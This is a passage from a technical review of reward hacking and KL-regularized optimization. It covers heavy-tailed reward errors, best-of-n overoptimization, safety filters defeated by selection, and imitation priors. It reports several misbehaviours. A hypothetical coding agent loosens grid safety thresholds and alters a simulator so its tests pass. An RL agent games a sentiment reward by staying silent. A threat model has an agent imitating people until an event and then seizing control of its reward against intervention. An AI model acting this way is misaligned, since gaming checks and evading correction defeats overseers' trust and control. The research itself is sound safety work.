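The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the poor answer scores highest. A developer who tested this reward model on ordinary output would be pleased with it, since under the prior its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality. Conditioning on the reward then gives:

| Temperature | Good | Mediocre | Poor | Expected quality |
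|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 52.3% | 45.5% | 2.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | under 0.1% | 23.2% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | under 0.1% | 69.0% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

At moderate temperatures the prior limits the damage, because the reward is right about the two common answers and the poor one is too rare to matter much. Below a temperature of about 0.008, the system does worse than it would with no reward. Similarly, the expected quality of best-of-n sampling peaks at 0.84 with four draws, and with 19 or more it is lower than that of a single random draw.

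The prior limits the damage here only up to a certain strength of conditioning, and the proxy scores don't show what that strength is. The poor answer scores just 0.02 points higher than the good one. If exploits could score arbitrarily high, there might be no safe strength.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and their answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

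exp(cx) × p(error > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every c > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a single extreme day can outweigh months of ordinary trading.

Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the prior and has a finite average there, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the prior. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain in average proxy reward, and that gain approaches zero as the divergence does.

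The proof uses a simple construction. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t². Build a new policy that produces such outputs with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs score more than t, so they raise the average by at least about 10 (about 20, if the tail keeps this shape). With t at one million, their probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of this increase:

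0.00001 × ln(10,000,000) - 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats

The same construction is ruinously expensive when rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

| t | New probability of a reward above t | Divergence, tail of 1/t² | Divergence, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 500 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 nats | 50,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 5 million nats |

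Other methods can raise the average of a normal distribution by 10 using fewer nats than this construction, but they all need at least 50. An exponential tail is the borderline case, where the construction takes about 10 nats however large t is.

The result also applies to language models, since nothing outside the model adds randomness as it writes a text. One can reweight the probabilities of whole texts by their scores and then calculate the probability of each next word.

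The new policy writes exactly as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so average true utility barely changes unless utility itself has extreme values, while the average proxy reward is much higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is slightly misleading, because the theorem is that all the optimization may fail to increase true utility, not that it ends in disaster.

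The formula for the KL-regularized optimum, the prior times exp(reward/temperature), also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. The average of that exponential under the prior is then infinite at every temperature, so the product can't be normalized and there is no posterior to sample from. A model that writes texts of limited length has a highest possible reward, so its rewards can't be truly heavy-tailed, but in practice it matters whether the rewards it can reach look heavy-tailed.

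The low-divergence policies that Kwa and colleagues describe are one family of high-scoring policies, and training won't necessarily find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which leaves room for utility to grow too. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence near a fixed target. A policy can then make its exploits more extreme without exceeding the target, either by using them less often or by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Once the average reward is high, letting ordinary answers get worse sacrifices less reward than using the exploits less often.

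### Why light tails can be safe

With light tails the picture can be much better, and the reason takes one line:

exp((utility + error)/T) = exp(utility/T) × exp(error/T)

If the error is independent of utility under the prior, the second factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels when we normalize. Utility then has the same distribution it would have had with a perfect reward. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the temperature is 0.5, average utility and average error each rise by 2. Of the 4 nats of divergence from the prior, 2 are wasted on raising the error and 2 go to raising utility, as the designer wanted. If utility has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the temperature falls, provided the tails are light enough for these averages to exist at every temperature.

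Hard conditioning has the same problem with heavy tails, even though it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove separate theorems for a system that only conditions on the proxy reward being above some level. As that level rises, average utility returns to its value under the prior if the errors are heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed. Both theorems require independence and slightly stricter definitions of heavy and light tails.

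To calculate how large the difference is, suppose utility is again normal with a mean of 0 under the prior, and the error either is normal or has a 1/x² chance of exceeding any x above 1.

| Share of outputs kept | Average utility, normal error | Average utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.002 |

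With the heavy-tailed error, an output that scores in the top millionth almost certainly does so because of its error, so its high score is almost no evidence of high utility. A quantilizer's bound on harm still holds in that last row, but it allows harm to become a million times as likely as under the prior, with almost no benefit.

### Errors that depend on quality

This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false for real reward models. Gans's example has three bounded rewards and essentially no tail, yet it ends at a quality of 0.40 because the error is +0.24 for the poor answer and -0.28 for the good one.

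Even errors that average zero at every level of utility aren't enough to keep utility growing. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between -1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range, because only those have errors. The paper gives the limiting utility as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs near the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given score. Either way, utility stops growing even though every tail is light.

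Dependence between error and answer quality can also make selection harmful. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze best-of-n under several kinds of error. When errors are independent of quality, best-of-n keeps improving as n grows if the errors are normal, levels off if they are exponential-type, and returns to the prior's average if they are heavy-tailed. But if errors vary most among low-quality answers, best-of-n can do worse than a random choice even when the errors are normal.

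Leo Gao and colleagues showed earlier that true quality starts to fall when optimizing a learned reward moves a policy too far from its prior, a pattern called overoptimization. Independent, light-tailed errors in the reward shouldn't produce this pattern, but a link between errors and quality may explain it. Kwa and colleagues suspect such a link because text that triggers a reward model's mistakes also tends to be text that people dislike.

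A reward with an upper limit rules out heavy tails. The simplest example is a pass-or-fail test, which a model can still pass by cheating. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts pass honestly and 0.1% pass by cheating. Conditioning on a pass then yields cheats 9% of the time, and conditioning harder can't raise that share. On a task where one attempt in a million passes honestly and one in 100,000 passes by cheating, the share is 91%. Limiting the reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its designers clipped them.

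### What the reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the written texts. The shape of Starling's score distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. The written texts are the more relevant case because nobody uses random tokens as a prior.

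Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for adversarial inputs, changing tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but its log-probability under the chat model was about -1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the prior by 13 nats but gain about 0.02 points of average reward. A prior protects against a reward error of up to T × ln(1/prior probability), so this exploit would become as likely as ordinary text only if the temperature fell to 0.0014.

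That is reassuring about one exploit, but less so about the millions of others that a stronger search might find, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out heavy tails. They also measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of its error, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove a light-tailed error. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds that Kwa and colleagues fitted no explicit model of the tail and didn't check whether such a fit would be stable.

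The researchers seem right to conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well. Part of the explanation must lie in the nature of the reward errors.

### A stricter penalty

If heavy tails defeat KL divergence, a developer could measure distance differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence, the family of measures that includes KL. The version of order 2 is

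ln Σ π(x)² / π₀(x)

where π is the policy and π₀ the prior. In the construction above, the outputs scoring over t contribute (10/t)² / (1/t²) = 100 to this sum, whatever t is. The divergence is therefore about ln 101, or 4.6 nats, even where KL divergence is 0.00015. Higher orders are stricter still. At infinite order, the measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output has become more likely, which is what a quantilizer caps.

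Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite when its tail falls like exp(-x^θ), with θ below 1. Such tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than the 1/t² tail in the example. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on individual tokens, the higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to a reference reward than the KL penalty did. But limiting how far the proxy can be inflated does not guarantee that utility will rise. It would not have helped much in Gans's example, where the poor answer needs to become only 50 times as likely for the policy to give it every time.

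### Selecting answers at run time

Reward hacking can happen without any training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that sample several answers and use a proxy reward to choose among them. They define hacking as a fall in true reward while the proxy reward and the divergence from the prior keep rising.

In their central theorem, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-n and exponential conditioning. The paper states it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, suppose that, in order of rising proxy score, outputs are ordinary, then excellent but rare, then bad and rarer, then excellent and rarest. As n grows, the true reward from best-of-n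 will rise, fall and rise again. The theorem is safer to use where the true reward of outputs changes direction at most once as their proxy score rises.

When true reward has a single peak, a developer can look for it with the researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, which uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best number of draws or the best temperature. The researchers tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model stood in for true reward, and the proxies were small reward models trained on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs true reward rose and then fell, and stopping at the peak avoided the loss. In others the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best policy was the unmodified prior.

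The results also apply, at least approximately, to the KL-regularized optimum. Khalaf and colleagues show that drawing a Poisson-distributed number of answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential posterior with the same average reward. This assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which can be achieved by replacing each score with its rank.

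Some mistakes in a reward only add computing time. Many reasoning systems score partial answers to decide which to continue. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that such a search stays efficient if the error in its step-by-step guidance is small relative to the number of steps. However, they define the target distribution using the final reward as given. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, errors in the guidance are errors in the approximation, whereas this section concerns errors in the target.

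### When a safety filter comes first

Discarding unsafe answers before choosing the best one can fail, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The filter wrongly passes a few unsafe answers, and the answer with the highest reward model score is then chosen from those that passed. If the unsafe answers are more likely than the safe ones to get extremely high scores, the chance of choosing an unsafe one approaches 100% as more answers are sampled.

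Even with a very accurate filter, choosing the highest-scoring answer can return an unsafe one. If unsafe answers that pass the filter make up 0.1% of the prior and outscore everything else, about 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of returning one. This can happen even if the reward's errors aren't heavy-tailed. In a simulated case, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. All errors in the reward were normally distributed, but they varied five times as much for the unsafe answers. The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

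The effect was much milder in real models. The researchers drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They filtered the answers with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier as the standard of safety. Only the reward model differs in the comparison below.

| Reward model | Unsafe selections, 1 draw | Unsafe selections, 256 draws |
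|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Selecting from more draws made one system less safe and the other safer, so it isn't useful to call best-of-n safe or dangerous in general. With 256 draws, only 1.6% of selections were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter. In the other unsafe selections, an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a rule that limits how far selection can concentrate on a few answers. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows, but the rule can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through. With the Skywork model, the rule did worse than plain best-of-n, at 8.7%. The researchers studied only independently drawn answers, and a search that keeps steering toward high scores might amplify the filter's mistakes more.

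Two studies from October 2026 looked further into the tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so incorrect answers may dominate the highest scores. The authors take this as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. Gui and colleagues found that failures in the tail were rare across several kinds of checkable tasks and occurred only in code generation. These findings can both be true, since the wider variation among incorrect answers only matters once selection is strong enough to reach the scores where incorrect answers dominate.

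### A theorem about catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a wrong reward leads to something much worse than the wasted effort and bad answers described above. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent acting at random would have done no harm, because getting such changes accepted takes skill.

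In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward over outcomes, and the agent knows its environment and maximizes the proxy perfectly. The designer does well to get more than some safety threshold of true value. Pursuing an arbitrary reward gives a much lower value, close to zero. The theorem says how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold from baseline)

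Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried. The baseline is the average value of pursuing an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The KL divergence is between two yes-or-no events, one with the attainability as its probability and the other with the baseline.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A million human judgments about which of two answers is better supply at most a million bits. But 2.3 billion bits is under 300 megabytes, which is possible to give a machine. The paper argues that realistic numbers are far larger, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent would need a list of millions or billions of such outcomes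 in case most were unattainable.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. Human preferences are not independent in this way, since a short statement such as "nobody should die" rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argues that this helps little if the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. But if there are a few large groups and a capable agent can nearly always reach each of them, the bound becomes small. I therefore think the theorem describes precisely how competence could lead to catastrophe, but is not evidence that it will.

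The same paper contains a result in favor of priors, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximizes the proxy reward minus a KL penalty, with a prior made up of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. Then for any limit on the proxy's information, some proxy within that limit, optimized at some strength, does better than the prior alone. This matches the three-answer example, where moderate conditioning beat both extremes. The theorem proves only that a good strength exists, and gives neither a way to find it nor the size of the gain. Its prior is also harmless because it contains no knowledge of the environment. Since a language model contains a great deal of knowledge about the world, showing that it is a harmless prior requires separate evidence.

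### What to measure

Gui and colleagues show that the effect of best-of-n depends on the curve of true quality against proxy-score rank for a model's answers to a prompt. The expected quality of best-of-n is a weighted average of this curve, and larger n puts more weight on the top-ranked answers. Selection can therefore start to do harm only if the curve turns down near the top, and the point where it turns indicates which values of n are at risk. In their tests, measuring this curve on separate data reliably predicted where capping n would help.

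To do this for a current system, developers could draw 10,000 answers per prompt and have careful judges, who don't see the scores, grade samples from the top 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The judges should also count severe failures, because average quality isn't enough. If they find none in 3,000 answers, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of severe failures is below 0.1%.

Estimating the shape of the reward's tail is easier because it needs no judges, but it is a poor substitute for judging the answers, since even a perfect estimate would not show whether the top answers are any good. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail for every prompt and adapts its selection rule to the result. The estimate depends on how many top scores are counted as the tail, because using few makes it noisy and using many includes ordinary answers.

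Training with RL can reach outputs that no sample of practical size would contain, so developers would need to save the model at several distances from the prior and grade each version in the same way. They could also run adversarial searches against the reward model and calculate the temperature at which each exploit becomes as likely as ordinary text. If strong searches found no exploit whose threshold was above the temperature in use, and graded quality was still rising at the distance where training stops, the prior would be limiting the damage from a wrong reward for that reward and those tasks. The test would be most informative for agents whose rewards come from sales, profits or other quantities that are themselves heavy-tailed.

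## Whether a learned prior can be trusted

The safety bounds above compare a system with its prior, so they help only if the prior rarely does harm. In practice the prior is a model trained to imitate people. It can score very well on the usual measure of imitation and still give some probability to actions those people would never take.

Suppose careful couriers never force a fire door, and a model trained on their records gives door-forcing a probability of 0.5%. Training minimizes the couriers' divergence from the model, which here is only 0.005 nats. A robot that copied the model exactly would have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the couriers, because it would sometimes force a fire door.

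Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use a similar example to show that a policy need not be close to people even if it is close to an imitator that is. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) has a related result for questions that were not in the training data, where any learned imitator might give an answer that some possible demonstrator never would.

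### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

To examine whether more data would solve this, Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that makes the best possible use of its data. It uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start out more probable, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights. Nobody can run this method, but it is a standard formal model of careful, open-minded prediction.

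In their setup, trusted people choose the early actions. An RL agent then takes over, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator. Now let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. The theorem is that for any target v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy π does better than v and satisfies

KL(π from imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

where one bit is about 0.69 nats. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something.

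| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| K(U) | Length of a program for the agent's utility function, which is very short if it only adds up rewards |
| K(E) | Length of a program that recognizes whether the event has happened |
| K(v × ξ) | Length of a program for one number, the target multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far |
| d | A small constant for the code that joins these parts, the same for every event and every utility function |

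The number v × ξ is needed to determine when the proof's search for a good policy can stop. Since v can be any target below the maximum, one can often choose it so that v × ξ is simple.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's collection with a twin that behaves identically until E happens and maximizes U from then on. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(-Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions before E, so data from that period cannot change this ratio. When E happens, programs with at least 2^(-Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predict maximizing U, and a policy that maximizes U has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits.

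Suppose the imitator is considering just two hypotheses about the couriers. Either they always wait for the porter to open a locked door, or they wait for the porter only until the first power cut and then force every locked door. If the extra clause takes 10 bits to describe, the second hypothesis starts out 1,024 times less probable. After 10,000 days without a power cut, both hypotheses have predicted every action correctly, so the odds are still 1,024 to 1.

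When the power fails, the imitator assigns a probability of 1/1,025 to forcing the first door, so the robot incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats for doing so. Once the robot has forced that door, Bayes' rule eliminates the first hypothesis and the imitator predicts forced doors with certainty, so forcing the remaining doors adds no penalty. The table compares this with an imitator that gives each forced door a separate 1 in 1,025 chance.

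| Doors forced | Cost with the switching hypothesis | Cost with separate chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 10 | 6.9 nats | 69 nats |
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 6,932 nats |

In the theorem, the agent is penalized only once for "maximize U from now on", which is a short instruction even if the resulting behavior is very complicated.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data only makes the simplest event that hasn't yet happened a little more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The event could be as simple as a clock reaching a round number. If nothing is urgent, the agent can imitate people until the event happens and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

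The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. It also implies harm only if achieving near-maximal utility is harmful, which depends on errors in the reward. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and stops people from intervening.

They don't reject KL divergence as the measure, because total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, does worse even when the prior is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Moving 1% of the probability to an unheard-of action adds as much to this distance as moving it to an ordinary one, so under this limit only reward-maximizing actions become more likely.

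### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. An RL agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's prior. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The agent's network could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

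The agents learned to stay silent. If the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. The agent limited to 20 nats of divergence from the prior did most of its diverging in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The agent limited to 10 nats used nearly all of them on the same switch but only partly succeeded.

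GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These results come from three training runs with 20 nats and three with 10. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its trained agent collected much less reward.

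When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A developer who looked only at the average divergence per token would have seen it fall by half. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make certain an event that the model gave a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even that many real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the agent is further from people than from the model, but they are guessing about the training data.

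They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and they say current systems are too weak to show the full failure. The experiment supports the claim that RL can push an imitator into simple behavior that its demonstrators wouldn't show. It doesn't test the claim that maximizing is simple enough to incur only a small KL penalty, because silence is simple for other reasons. Language models also tend to repeat patterns already in a text, and this alone could keep the penalty for continued silence small.

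Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian either. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers fell short of Bayesian behavior in a flight recommendation task. This weakens the link between the theorem and real models. A model that departs from Bayes' rule could give odd behavior either more or less probability than the rule would, so the finding isn't reassuring by itself.

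### How tightly developers hold models to the prior

Cohen and colleagues write that all leading language models are KL-regularized to a predictive model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, however, covers some methods that drop all regularization, though most keep a KL term. Another method, ProRL, periodically replaces the prior with a recent copy of the trained model, because the growing penalty would otherwise stall training. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counts drift that occurred before that copy was made.

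The penalty also tends to be weak. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that a stronger one would keep the model from improving much. In the case the paper analyzes, a penalty this weak pulls the model back strongly only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that standard practice uses minimal penalties, and found that a KL penalty wasn't enough to keep training both stable and improving.

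A small penalty can still be useful. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that a coefficient of 0.005 or less kept the policy from collapsing early and made offline tests better predictors of online success. These three papers show how the penalty affects training, but not how it affects safety, because none of them measured harm.

### Withholding probability and asking for help

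Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action, as described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis it kept. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

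| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the porter | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Ring the front desk | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Force the door | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 20% |

In the power cut, one hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the couriers waiting, and the other assigns probability 1 to them forcing the door. The minimum probability for each action is therefore zero, so the imitator always asks, provided α is small enough for it to have kept the second hypothesis. One answer then eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

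The guarantee follows almost immediately. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people themselves would. Therefore

KL(π from pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π from people)

and any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the people. If they would never force a door, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite budget can pay for it. The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 - α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that is 99%.

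Cohen and colleagues sum up regularizing to an ordinary Bayesian imitator as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". With the pessimistic imitator, the principle becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". A robot in its first power cut doesn't know whether couriers would force the door open, so it may try under the first principle but not under the second.

The cost is how often the imitator may have to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

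sum over all steps of (probability of asking)³ ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite, requests must eventually become rare. But with three actions and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 7 × 10³¹, so it guarantees nothing within any realistic time. The separate bound on rare disasters, for an imitator running without an RL agent, is also weak. With the same values, it constrains only events so unlikely under the demonstrator that their probability starts with about 18 billion zeros after the decimal point.

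These are worst cases, and the results were much better in a simulation. An imitator with about half a million hypotheses learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. However, the true hypothesis was deliberately included in its list, and a model of human behavior would need a far longer list.

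Nobody has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. They also expect that staying close to human behavior would limit an agent to "decently-superhuman performance".

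### Agreement among several models

A more practical relative of this idea appeared in 2025. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it / average of all k probabilities

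The algorithm abstains if it accepts nothing in R rounds. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. For 20 rounds, that limit is 12%, but the limit on the chance of an unsafe output rises to 20 times the safest models' average.

In a small test, one of three image sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none across 30 prompts, and with four rounds it never abstained. But the compromised source was easy to expose because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own pictures and 0 to everything else.

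Long texts are the main obstacle. If two safe models overlapped by 90% on each word, independently, their overlap on a 100-word answer would be about 0.003%, and the algorithm would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers. The method also doesn't protect against mistakes that all the models share, which matters if they learned from much the same text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes excluding models that repeatedly cause sampling to fail.

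*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far from any it has seen, rather than when its hypotheses disagree. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof requires a measure of distance under which similar situations call for similar behavior. The guarantee also weakens quickly as it takes more numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, reducing the bound on the average shortfall from the mentor's reward tenfold takes 10^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many for one number and 10²² for ten.

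### The opposite error in robots

A neural network can be far too confident in unfamiliar situations, whereas the ideal imitator stays too uncertain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose prior was a network trained to copy an expert. For each state, the network predicts an average action and a spread around it. The spread was reasonable near the demonstrations but fell almost to zero away from them, even though the network had no data there on what the expert would do.

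This makes the KL penalty explode. If the robot's policy and the prior have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

(difference between their average actions)² / (2σ²)

If the robot's average action differs from the prior's by 0.5, and both have standard deviation σ, the penalty is 0.125 nats when σ is 1, 12.5 when it is 0.1 and 1,250 when it is 0.01. When σ is small in situations where the prior has little data, the penalty forces the robot to copy a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect of a small spread by comparing priors with the same average actions but different spreads, and found that learning became more unstable or slower as the spread shrank.

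Setting a minimum spread, adding regularization and using ensembles all failed to solve the problem. The researchers solved it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a door-opening task with 25 demonstrations, they again kept the average actions the same and changed only how the prior estimated its spread. The robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with the network-based estimates. However, the Gaussian process made training slower. On another task with 15,000 data points, each round took 47 seconds instead of 12.

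*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to π0.5, a large robot-control model. They train a small policy alongside it, using a reward that favors demonstrated actions in familiar states and is zero in unfamiliar ones. This reward requires a network whose predictions return to a neutral prior away from the data. The method reached at least 90% success on five of six simulated tasks.

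These fixes improve performance, but they respond to uncertainty in the opposite way from the pessimistic imitator. A Gaussian process spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar states, so almost any action there carries a small penalty and the robot explores. The pessimistic imitator assigns low probability to every action in those states, so each carries a large penalty and the agent asks for help. Exploring is sensible in a simulator, but not where a mistake is permanent. The ensemble result also suggests a risk in building a pessimistic imitator from several networks, because networks that are all overconfident may not disagree where they should. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that a cautious policy, which meets the safety limits with high probability, is available from the start.

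### Testing a pretrained model as a prior

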